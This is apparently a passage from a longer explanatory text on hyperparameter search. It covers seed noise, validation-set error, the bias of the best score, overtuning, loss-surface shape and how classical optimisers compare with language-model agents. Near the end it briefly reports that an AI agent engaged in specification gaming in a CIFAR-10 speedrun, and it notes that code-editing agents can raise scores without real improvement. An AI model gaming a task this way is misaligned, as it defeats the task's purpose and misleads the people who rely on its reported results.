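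The rest came from how one counts computation and model size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attaches more importance to this. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding weights, which make up a large share of a small model's weights. Pearce and Song took Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, removed the embedding weights from the count, and simulated models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range. The exponent for model size rose to between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had published. Pearce and Song then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million weights and got exponents of 0.49 with all the weights counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

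The two explanations overlap, since Porian and colleagues also found a large effect from the last layer, which is as large as the embedding. Pearce and Song used tiny models and didn't examine warmup. Porian and colleagues' account of the tuning choices is more convincing because their runs used roughly as much compute as Kaplan and colleagues' runs.

Poor tuning distorts such studies because it doesn't affect all model sizes equally. Porian and colleagues found that better warmup and optimiser settings greatly lowered the loss of models trained with little compute but hardly changed it for those trained with more. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues measured the same trend with random search. The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million weights to 28.1% for models with 134 million. A small model therefore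 needs a more thorough search than a large one before its results can be extrapolated.

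## Random seeds, limited validation data and the bias of the best score

If the owner of the photographs ran the 30-trial search again, it would probably return a different configuration with a different score, for three reasons. Training the same configuration with another seed gives a network that makes different mistakes. Another 5,000 validation photographs would include more or fewer hard ones. And another 30 random draws would give different configurations, with a 21% chance that none is among the best 5% the sampler produces.

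The effect of the validation set is the easiest to calculate. If a network has a true accuracy of p, each validation example is like the toss of a biased coin, and the accuracy measured on n examples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a true accuracy of p = 0.8 and a validation set of n = 1,000 examples, the standard error is √(0.16/1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. A network with a true accuracy of 80% will therefore score between about 77.5% and 82.5% on 95% of such validation sets. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. For the photograph classifier, with an error rate of 6% on 5,000 photographs, the standard error is 0.34 points.

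### Lucky seeds

A seed that gives a higher test score may not produce a better network. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 copies of a small image network on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each, changing only the seed. The average test accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

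The networks were almost equally good, but each got a different selection of the borderline photographs wrong. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one photograph correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If errors on the two photographs were independent, 21.97% of the networks should have got both right, and 21.83% did. Assuming that errors on all the photographs are independent, and that each photograph has its own error rate, predicts a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 percentage points, close to the measured 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of new photographs would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

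For tasks with two classes, there is a simple formula for this noise. Two networks trained with different seeds tend to disagree on a share of examples about equal to their error rate e. With two classes, each disagreement means that exactly one of them is wrong, and either is equally likely to be the one. On n examples, the difference between their error counts therefore has a variance of about en. Half of this comes from each network, so the variance of one network's error rate is about

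e/(2n)

Jordan proves this formula from a more general property of trained networks. It predicted the noise very closely on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10.

For a well-trained classifier, rerunning a good configuration in the hope of a lucky seed is therefore pointless, because the network from any run will do about as well on new photographs. But the validation score from a single run is still noisy. On the owner's 5,000 validation photographs, changing the seed would typically move the score by about 0.21 points, and configurations B and C are only 0.3 points apart.

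In some cases the seed does change how good the network is. After four epochs, the standard deviation in Jordan's experiment was 0.56 points, and an estimated 0.52 of that came from real differences between networks. A search that drops configurations after a few epochs, as successive halving does, therefore partly chooses between seeds. Jordan also ran 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT-large, a language model from 2018, on a small data set. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, of which an estimated 2.08 would carry over to new examples, so picking the best of several runs can help there. For the smaller BERT-base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between seeds in its fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling error that people usually quote.

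Another exception is test data unlike the training data. Jordan's ImageNet classifiers differed by an estimated 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photos and by 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose that 100 configurations are equally good and each gets one run. Each score is then the same true value plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The chance that all 100 noise terms are below zσ is Φ(z)¹⁰⁰, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This reaches one half when Φ(z) = 0.9931, which is at z = 2.46. The luckiest configuration therefore appears about 2.5σ better than it is. The exact average for k configurations is

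κ_k = ∫ z d[Φ(z)ᵏ]

in units of σ, and for k = 100 it is 2.51.

In their study of hyperparameter loss surfaces, Lourie and colleagues retrained eight configurations of an 18-layer network 128 times each on ImageNet. For the better configurations, the noise was close to normal, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 points of error, which is a realistic value for σ.

| Equally good configurations, one run each | Average bias of the best score | With σ = 0.12 points |
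|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.18 |
| 30 | 2.04σ | 0.25 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 0.39 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of trials, but it never averages out, because the search always keeps the luckiest score.

The bias is smaller when the configurations really differ, because the winner is then more likely to have earned its place. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive its size for candidates whose true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s. If the noise is independent with standard deviation σ, the measured scores have a spread of √(s² + σ²), and a share σ²/(s² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average is luck. The bias is therefore

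κ_k σ²/√(s² + σ²)

With 100 configurations and noise of standard deviation σ = 0.12 points, the best observed score exceeds that configuration's true score by an average of 0.21 points if the true scores have standard deviation s = 0.12, and by 0.07 points if s = 0.5. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that the true scores are normally distributed, which is seldom the case in a random search, since some configurations fail badly.

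With very small validation sets, the bias can be larger than any plausible improvement. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, and a rewrite was kept if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on questions the search had not used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The search chose instructions rather than hyperparameters, but like a hyperparameter search, it kept the candidate with the best noisy score.

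One can calculate the gain that luck alone would produce and compare it with the observed gain. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) does this for GEPA, a program that improves prompts by trial and error. In one search, GEPA compared nine candidates on 100 questions. If none had been a real improvement, the best would still have appeared better by a median of 2.6 points, which is more than the observed gain of 1.3. In another search, with three candidates, luck alone would have produced a gain of less than 4.9 points in 95% of cases. The observed gain was 5.1 points, and accuracy on new questions also rose, by 7.6 points.

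### Overtuning

A biased score doesn't necessarily mean a bad choice. If 100 configurations are equally good, the search can't pick a wrong one, even though it reports too good a score. The damage is worse when a lucky score displaces a better configuration. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning. Let λ₁, …, λ_t be the successive incumbents of a search, and let test(λ) be the true error on new data of the model trained with λ. Then

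overtuning = test(λ_t) − min test(λ_i)

where the minimum runs over all incumbents so far. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement that any incumbent made on the first one, test(λ₁) − min test(λ_i).

Suppose the photograph search starts with a configuration whose true error is 8.1%, then finds C, with 6.1%, and then replaces C with B, with 6.4%. The overtuning is 0.3 points. The search had gained 2 points and then lost 0.3, so the relative overtuning is 15%. A value above 100% means the search ended with a configuration worse than the one it started with.

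Schneider and colleagues calculated relative overtuning for seven published collections of tuning results: FCNet, LCBench, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo, PD1 and data from a study of reshuffled validation splits. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. In about 10% of runs, the selected configuration did worse on new data than the first or default one.

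These percentages exclude the roughly 38.5% of all runs in which no incumbent improved on the first by at least 0.001, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Schneider and colleagues left these runs out because dividing by such a small gain would give meaningless ratios. Some of the excluded runs may also have ended with a worse configuration than they started with, so the 10% is not a failure rate for tuning in general.

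The FCNet, LCBench and PD1 collections showed very little overtuning. In TabRepo and the reshuffling data, more than half of the runs showed some overtuning, and more than 15% ended worse than they began.

Overtuning is most likely on small data sets. Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 random searches from the reshuffling study, each with 500 configurations, on data sets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. Other things being equal, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 almost halved the odds of any overtuning. Five repeats of five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds by 38% compared with a single validation set. Longer searches increased the odds, though the effect levelled off. Flexible models such as neural networks and boosted trees were more prone to overtuning than a penalised linear model.

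Two other experiments suggest that the problem is usually mild. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test regret fell together over 200 trials, with only a small gap between them. Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on test data gave a measurable advantage after only three configurations on three language tasks and a small artificial task, and after about 15 on CIFAR-10. But when they tuned every model on test data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, although comparing a model tuned on test data with one tuned on validation data is still unfair.

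### Seeds in language-model pretraining

Pretraining a large language model takes so much compute that researchers often run each configuration only once. According to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion weights used a single run per method. *SPICE* (2026) also uses one seed per configuration, to save compute for hyperparameter tuning. To indicate the noise between seeds, it cites a study of models with 134 million weights, in which the validation loss had a standard deviation of at most 0.011 over four seeds. The difference between two single runs could then have a standard deviation of up to 0.016, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

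*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of repeated runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, which had sudden jumps in the loss and ended with unusual accuracy. Someone who had only one of those two runs might have blamed the configuration. Even similar models often disagreed on individual questions, with agreement of only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is consistent with Jordan's finding that seeds change which mistakes a network makes more than how many.

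One run per option can be enough if the effect is large. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text by training a model of 400 million weights five times on each version. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of just under 0.004, and every run on the better text scored higher than every run on the other. With this gap, one run on each version would rank them correctly about 99% of the time.

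Smaller effects can change direction between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a preliminary training stage on models of 3 billion weights, with three seeds for each approach. Gains on two language benchmarks held for every seed, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* mostly uses three seeds per configuration. At two of its three training lengths, one variant raised the loss with some seeds and lowered it with others. Another variant was worse with every seed at all three lengths. One run with 1.3 billion weights diverged, while two others with the same settings did not.

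Researchers can estimate how much benchmark scores vary between pretraining runs without repeating the pretraining. *Signal and Noise* (2025) finds that this variation correlates strongly with the variation between the last few checkpoints of one run. The R² was 0.82 for runs with different starting weights and 0.86 for runs with different data orders. Evaluating a few extra checkpoints takes very little compute compared with another pretraining run, but it can't reveal a rare failure that happens only with other seeds.

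### Reasoning benchmarks and reinforcement learning

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so even a fully trained model's score on a test varies from run to run. This variation is large on short tests such as AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions in the versions researchers use. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, its score has a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points.

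*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) reports that the scores of nine reasoning models, each evaluated with 20 seeds and no retraining, had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, since the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers cannot exceed 9.1 points. In a separate table, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7% over ten seeds on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On a test with 500 questions, the same model's standard deviation over three seeds was only 0.3 points.

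Several published improvements disappeared in this re-evaluation. The OpenRS developers had reported that further training this small model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised its score by 10 to 15 points. In the new tests, the three OpenRS versions scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, not significantly better than the original model. Another version, DeepScaleR, reached 37.0%, and its gains held on other tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds on such small benchmarks. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) points out that two sets of five runs can differ noticeably, so five may be too few.

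More samples and more questions reduce the noise in a score. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) averages the scores of eight answers to each question. Across three evaluation seeds, the 7-billion-weight model OLMo-3-7B-Think still scored between 67.9% and 71.7% on AIME 2024. Its average score over four competitions ranged only from 62.2% to 63.5%.

These repeats don't measure how much the result would change if someone trained the model again. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code by reinforcement learning, the standard deviation over three training seeds was below 0.5 points for models with 32 billion weights and about 0.7 to 1.0 for those with 7 billion, and the order of the methods stayed the same. *Why2Speak* (2026) used three seeds for each of two reward rules, and under one rule the effect changed sign between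 seeds. The effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of how much a model's behaviour depends on its reasoning. Each was statistically significant by itself because the test allowed for noise within a run but not between runs.

With three seeds, the spread of scores is hard to estimate. If the noise is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it. With ten seeds it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value, and with 50 from 0.8 to 1.2 times. In *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (2026), Che, Tseng and colleagues thought that ten or fewer seeds might be too few to compare how much different configurations' scores vary between seeds, so they ran 512 configurations with 50 seeds each on 19 reinforcement-learning tasks.

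### What it costs to reduce the noise

Averaging R runs of a configuration divides the standard deviation of the seed noise, σ, by √R. For a difference of Δ between two configurations to be twice its standard error, the owner needs about 8σ²/Δ² runs of each. With σ = 0.21 points, as estimated for the photograph classifier, a difference of 0.3 points requires four runs of each configuration, and a difference of 0.1 points requires 36. Running all 30 configurations 36 times each would take one machine 90 days.

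Repeating only the promising configurations takes less compute than repeating all of them. In the example with 100 equally good configurations and σ = 0.12, if someone reruns the best ten, ten times each, and ranks them by the new scores alone, the bias of the best score falls from 0.30 points to 0.06 and total compute doubles. Including the old scores in the averages would keep part of the bias.

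Repeated runs don't remove the noise from the validation set, because every run is scored on the same photographs. The owner's standard error of 0.34 points combines about 0.21 from the seed and 0.26 from the choice of photographs (the squares of the two add up to the square of the total). Averaging over more seeds reduces only the first part, so it can't bring the standard error below 0.26.

Comparing configurations on the same photographs removes much of this remaining noise without requiring more photographs. B made 300 mistakes and C made 315. Suppose both got the same 210 photographs wrong, so that B alone missed 90 and C alone missed 105. Only these 195 photographs affect the comparison, and the difference of 15 has a standard error of about √195, or 14. If each network had been tested on a separate set of 5,000 photographs, the standard error would be about 24. Separate sets would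 have to be about three times as large to match the precision of using the same photographs. The difference is still only about one standard error, so the owner has little reason to prefer B.

Pairing runs by seed is less reliable, because a shared seed helps only if it affects both methods in the same way. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares two training methods with the same three seeds and finds gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. The mean gain is 3.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.64 to 4.65, so the improvement is clear, but the gains vary slightly more than they would if the runs had been unrelated. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can produce as much variation as changing the whole seed, so any real change of method may remove the benefit of sharing a seed.

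Fresh test data remove the bias in the winner's score, provided the owner uses them only after choosing the winner. The owner's 10,000 test photographs would give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.24 points, but they can't be used for training or selection. Small test sets also give noisy estimates. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Statistical corrections for the bias need no extra data, but *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that common ones make the estimate more variable, sometimes so much that it is no longer clear whether the winner is worth using.

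Nested cross-validation can be used when there are too few examples for a separate test set. It divides the data into, say, five parts, sets one aside, and runs the entire search on the other four, using cross-validation within them to score each configuration. It then retrains the winning configuration on those four parts and tests it on the fifth. The whole process is repeated until each part has been set aside once. With 30 configurations and five inner parts, this takes 750 training runs, plus five to retrain the winners, compared with 30 for a search with a single validation set. Each of the five searches may select a different configuration, so the result estimates how well the search procedure does on such data. Getting a model to use still requires one more search.

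Setting data aside can also make the choice of configuration worse. Schneider and colleagues describe a study in which Lévesque tuned support vector machines on 118 data sets. Reserving extra data for the final selection led to worse models because it left less data for the search. Changing the split between training and validation data from trial to trial improved the models, especially with a single validation set. In Schneider and colleagues' own analysis, this reshuffling slightly increased overtuning on average, but clearly reduced it when they used a single validation set and scored models by ROC AUC, a measure of ranking quality.

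A search can also vary the number of repeats per configuration. Che and colleagues propose a method that runs each new configuration at least twice and continues until its upper confidence bound falls below the incumbent's lower bound, or until it reaches 20 runs. The score rewards a high average and penalises variation between runs. On tasks where all the methods removed three-quarters of the initial regret, this one needed an average of 194 training runs, compared with 305 when every configuration had 20 runs. Running every configuration only twice reduced the average to 148 but usually led to a worse final choice. The method did least well on tasks where good configurations were rare, because it repeated mediocre ones many times before it found a strong incumbent.

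## How smoothly scores vary across configurations in practice

Trials can't rule out a hidden dip between them, but such dips need not be common. To see how scores vary on real problems, researchers have trained models at thousands or even millions of configurations. The results were extremely jagged at the edge of the region where training works, and fairly smooth among the good configurations inside it.

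### The edge of successful training

For a loss with one weight and constant curvature h, training converges below a learning rate of 2/h and diverges above it. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) mapped the boundary between convergence and divergence for a small network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights. Each run trained on 272 random examples for 500 or 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The two layers had separate learning rates, which varied over a grid, while the starting weights and data stayed the same.

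Each map covered 4,096 values of each learning rate, or about 17 million runs. About 50 successive maps zoomed in on the border between converging and diverging runs, each doubling the magnification. New detail kept appearing over more than ten powers of ten, until the zoom reached the limit of 64-bit precision. A shape that stays intricate at every scale is a fractal. The best-known example, the Mandelbrot set, comes from repeating z ← z² + c and asking for which c the values stay bounded. Gradient descent also repeats one formula many times, and Sohl-Dickstein asked for which learning rates the loss stays bounded.

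A smooth curve has a fractal dimension of 1 and a filled area has a dimension of 2. Sohl-Dickstein's estimates for the borders range from 1.17 to 1.98, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which reports fractal-like borders for transformers too. The estimates cover six set-ups, including one with ReLUs, one with small random batches and one with no activation functions.

Even a simple loss function can produce such a border. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) adds a cosine ripple to simple loss functions and finds that the border becomes fractal once the ripple is strong enough to make the loss non-convex. For example, w²/2 + a cos(kw) is non-convex when ak² exceeds 1.

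With smooth activation functions, the loss after 500 steps is still a smooth function of the learning rates, so its slope is bounded by some constant L. But near the border L would be so large that a certificate based on this Lipschitz constant would require an impractical number of trials, (L/2ε)ᵈ.

The effect on an ordinary search is probably much smaller. Sohl-Dickstein saw fractal structure only at the border, and not everywhere along it. When the first layer's learning rate is tiny, training becomes linear regression, whose border is not fractal. The maps also hold the seed fixed. Another seed would put the fine detail elsewhere, so the objective f, which averages over seeds, should change more gradually than the score of a single run. But a search can't just avoid the border, because the best configurations are typically close to it. A single trial there may fail at a learning rate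 that works well with most seeds.

### Surfaces with one valley

*AutoML Loss Landscapes* (Pushak and Hoos, 2022) studied whole search spaces, using grids of finished trials for eight tuning problems with 3 to 11 hyperparameters. Four involved a small neural network on different data sets, with 62,208 configurations each. The other four involved boosted decision trees, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a topic model.

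Their test for a single valley starts at the best configuration on the grid and checks which others it can reach by changing one hyperparameter by one grid step at a time, without the loss ever falling. Each loss may take any value within its 95% confidence interval. If the test can't reach some configuration, there must be another valley. To check that the intervals weren't so wide that any surface would pass, Pushak and Hoos shuffled the losses among the configurations. The test rejected every shuffled surface.

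Five of the seven surfaces with usable confidence intervals passed the test. The other two were both from the neural network, and the test could not reach 3 configurations on one and 41 on the other. Those 41 formed 18 small valleys, and the deepest was only 6.3% of the range from the best loss to the 95th percentile. The topic model had no confidence intervals because each configuration was measured only once, but an error of 1.36% in its losses could explain every extra valley.

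None of the eight surfaces was convex. The neural network often performed well at low learning rates, but at higher rates its results abruptly became poor and then levelled off. This shape has a single valley but is not convex.

One apparent ridge in the loss was an artifact of the time limit. For the boosted trees, the middle of three values of one hyperparameter had a far higher loss than its neighbours, because four of its five runs had exceeded the 960-second limit and the software had recorded their error as 100%. The ridge disappeared when Pushak and Hoos repeated the experiment with 21 values, but a search in practice would have had only the original results.

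These results don't rule out hidden dips, because a grid can't show anything narrower than its spacing. For the boosted trees, each of ten of the eleven hyperparameters was tested at only three values, and the grid still took about two million runs and 14.7 years of processor time. The results do make it unlikely that these problems have many broad, deep valleys far apart, the kind of surface that would most often trap a search.

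### The noisy quadratic law

A surface with one valley can still be steep or flat near the bottom. Lourie and colleagues measured this on hyperparameter loss surfaces by drawing 1,024 random configurations in each of three settings.

| Model and task | Hyperparameters tuned | Share of scores that follow the law |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with 33 million weights, trained on web text | 6 | 44% |
| DeBERTaV3, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | 57% |
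| ResNet18, trained to classify ImageNet photographs | 8 | 34% |

Their law starts from a quadratic approximation. Near the best configuration λ*, the objective is roughly

f(λ) ≈ α + ½(λ − λ*)ᵀH(λ − λ*)

where α is the lowest value and H holds the curvatures. The configurations with an objective of at most y then fill an ellipsoid. Its width in each direction is proportional to √(y − α), so if γ directions matter, its volume is proportional to (y − α)^(γ/2). Random draws are spread almost evenly over such a small region, so the probability that a draw has an objective of at most y is

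F(y) = ((y − α)/(β − α))^(γ/2)

The formula reaches 1 at the constant β, which is fitted to the good scores and so may not be the worst score in the search. The exponent contains γ, the effective number of hyperparameters. Measured scores also include noise from the seed. Lourie and colleagues model this noise as normally distributed with the same standard deviation everywhere, which is consistent with their repeated runs of the better ResNet18 configurations.

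The formula shows how quickly random search improves. Let Δ be the remaining gap, y − α. One draw lands within Δ of the best with probability

p = (Δ/(β − α))^(γ/2)

and k draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For small p, an even chance of at least one hit therefore takes about 0.69/p draws, or

k ≈ 0.69 · ((β − α)/Δ)^(γ/2)

Halving the gap Δ multiplies the number of trials k by 2^(γ/2), which is 2 if γ = 2 and 8 if γ = 6. In the table, β − α is 10 percentage points.

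| Gap to the best objective | Draws for an even chance, γ = 2 | Draws for an even chance, γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | 690 |
| 0.5 points | 14 | 5,500 |
| 0.25 points | 28 | 44,000 |
| 0.1 points | 69 | 690,000 |

Combined with the rule of 59, the law also gives a bound on regret. The best 5% of draws have a regret of at most 0.05^(2/γ) times (β − α), which in this example is 0.5 points for γ = 2 and 3.7 points for γ = 6.

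Lourie and colleagues measured low values of γ. They ran the same search, with seven hyperparameters, on three image networks from different periods and estimated γ = 2 for all three. For two language models, each with five hyperparameters, γ was 1, so halving the gap would take only about 1.4 times as many trials. Lourie and colleagues suggest that γ depends more on the hyperparameters being searched than on the network.

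Bouttier and colleagues found that the number of trials needed to certify a quadratic minimum grows in the same way, but with d, the total number of hyperparameters, in place of γ.

### What an interval for the best score assumes

Fitting the law gives an estimate of α, the best expected score in the search space, with a confidence interval. For the photograph classifier, the interval might run from an error of 5.6% to 5.9%. The owner could compare this with the incumbent's error and stop searching if the difference is small. But like a Gaussian process bound, the interval is valid only if its assumptions hold, so it doesn't guarantee that the incumbent is close to the best.

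The interval covers only configurations inside the chosen ranges. Suppose the error is still falling at the top of the learning-rate range, so the best configuration in the search space lies on that edge. Moving away from the edge raises the error in proportion to the distance rather than its square. The learning rate then contributes a factor of Δ instead of √Δ to the share of draws whose error is within Δ of the best. The formula still fits, but with a γ that is too high by one. A good fit is therefore no evidence against better configurations outside the chosen ranges.

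The interval also assumes that the quadratic holds all the way to the minimum. Even 1,024 random trials have a 36% chance of missing a separate dip that takes up a thousandth of the sampling distribution. If they missed it, the fit would describe the main valley correctly but give the wrong α.

Lourie and colleagues prove their law for the case without noise. They assume that the objective is three times continuously differentiable and has a single minimum inside the search ranges, where every hyperparameter matters. They say the last condition rarely holds in practice, so they assume the objective is constant in the directions that don't matter. They also choose by eye the score at which the law starts to apply, and treat that choice as fixed in the calculation.

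Lourie and colleagues used the same 48 trials to predict the outcome of longer searches with and without the assumed formula. The confidence bands became uninformative after about 8 trials without the formula but stayed informative beyond 48 with it. The additional precision came from the assumption, which the close fit to 1,024 scores makes reasonable for similar searches.

### Why good settings are often easy to reach

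The strongest evidence comes from a deliberately crude search. Pushak and Hoos started at the worst configuration on each grid and tuned every hyperparameter once, in random order, keeping the best value before moving to the next. On all seven surfaces with confidence intervals, every order they tried ended at a configuration statistically tied with the best. On the topic model, five of the six possible orders found the exact best configuration. The search worked even though the hyperparameters interacted. On the neural-network surfaces, interactions among all nine had a measurable effect in at least a fifth of the grid.

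Simple local search also does well outside such grids. *Frugal Optimization for Cost-related Hyperparameters* (Wu, Wang and Huang, 2020) describes a method that starts from a configuration that takes little compute to train. It then repeatedly picks a random direction and tries a move of fixed length. If that is no better, it tries the opposite move, and if neither helps, it stays put. On most of the paper's tasks, which involved boosted trees and neural networks, this method beat random search and four versions of Bayesian optimisation.

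Together with the low values of γ, these results are good evidence that a few dozen sensible trials will often come close to the best configuration in the search space. Any of these problems may have a hidden dip, but someone who needs a working classifier has little reason to worry about it.

A statistical tie means only that two confidence intervals overlap, so the crude search may have missed small improvements. Wu, Wang and Huang's method also has a weaker guarantee than its results suggest. For a smooth convex objective with d hyperparameters, its regret after K steps shrinks like √(d/K), which avoids grid search's exponential dependence on d. For a non-convex objective, the proof guarantees only that the gradient becomes small. All eight of Pushak and Hoos's surfaces were non-convex, so the proof would not guarantee finding the optimum on any of them.

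The regularity has also been hard to exploit. In *Experimental Procedures for Exploiting Structure in AutoML Loss Landscapes*, Pushak and Hoos modified BOHB, a method that combines Bayesian optimisation with Hyperband. One version used a convex quadratic as its surrogate model, and another used a model without interactions between hyperparameters. Neither version consistently matched the original on five real problems.

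Artificial examples suggested why each surrogate can fail. The quadratic surrogate assumes that the loss rises equally fast on both sides of the optimum, which is often false. The other surrogate fails on functions such as |x − y|, where tuning either x or y alone reaches the minimum, but the best value of each depends entirely on the other. Real hyperparameters can also depend on each other. Among the best 5% of configurations for one neural network, the learning rate and the momentum decay rate had a correlation of 0.83.

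People had chosen the architecture, optimiser and list of hyperparameters for these searches because years of work had shown that they performed well. Some of the ranges were still wide, such as Llama's learning rates, which covered four powers of ten. For AlexNet, an image network from 2012, the quadratic law fitted only 18% of the scores, compared with 36% for ResNet18 in the same search.

### Classical search against language-model agents

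*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* compares nine search methods on a harder problem, tuning 14 hyperparameters for a language model of about 50 million weights. In large regions of the search space, training could not run. Each trial trained the model for five minutes, and each method had 24 hours of training time for each of three seeds. Scores are in bits per byte of validation text, so lower is better. TPE, one of the classical methods, models where good and bad configurations lie and proposes new ones that resemble the good ones more than the bad ones. CMA-ES draws configurations from a normal distribution, which it repeatedly moves and reshapes towards the best results.

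| Method | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.991 | – |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 | 5% |

Random search ran more trials than TPE but improved on the default only about a quarter as much. More than half of its trials failed because the model exceeded the memory limit. The more successful methods learned to avoid such configurations. A memory limit is a much more ordinary cause of abrupt changes in score than a fractal border, but it probably wastes far more trials.

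The outcome also depended heavily on the random seed. CMA-ES reached 0.9741 with its best seed, well ahead of TPE's average, but only 0.9829 with its worst. The 0.0088 gap between them is five times the difference between the two methods' averages. Someone who ran CMA-ES once could have concluded that it was clearly better than TPE or clearly worse. Three seeds are not enough to rank the two. Even a good method can run for a whole day and end with a much worse configuration than it finds with another seed.

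When Qwen3.5-27B chose values for the same 14 settings, it soon concentrated on a narrow region and hardly improved on the default. Language models were more useful as assistants. A hybrid called Centaur runs CMA-ES but shows a language model the optimizer's internal state and lets it replace the proposal in 30% of trials. Centaur averaged 0.9763 with Qwen3.5-27B and 0.9739 with Claude Opus 4.6. In one successful trial, the model used background knowledge that CMA-ES lacks to change a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, and to choose an attention pattern that saves memory. When Qwen3.5-27B made 80% of the proposals, the average worsened to 0.9902.

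### Search spaces without a fixed boundary

In the last two rows of the table, the language model could rewrite anything in the training script, including the architecture, the optimiser and the training loop. This larger space includes every combination of the original 14 settings, so its best configuration is at least as good as the best one in the original space. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 only matched TPE.

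Newer agents may well do better than those of March 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that public models now usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 edited the code to beat the best known solution in a contest to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible on one graphics processor. As the title indicates, there was also specification gaming, or meeting the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. An agent that can edit the code may find ways to raise its score without improving the training method, while a search over 14 numbers can hardly do so.

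Some of the largest gains come from changes that no list of hyperparameters would have included. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small language model quickly. In October 2024, a new optimiser, Muon, cut the record by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Even a perfect search over AdamW's settings would not have found it. The script that the nine methods tuned in 2026 already used Muon, so they all started with this improvement.

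*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) tries to measure how much architecture and hyperparameters each affect scores. Two language-model agents ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. In the subset that Li analysed, architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and hyperparameters within an architecture explained 6%. It is plausible that architecture matters more, but the percentages depend on which architectures the agents tried, since including a few very poor ones raises architecture's share. Li also appears to be connected with the software that ran the experiments, and the reported best scores differ between parts of the paper.

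The earlier guarantees don't apply to a search over code. A Lipschitz bound needs a distance between configurations, and there is no obvious distance between two training scripts. The rule of 59 needs independent draws from a fixed distribution, but an agent changes its proposals as it learns. Regret is also hard to define, because nobody can describe the full set of scripts the agent might have written.

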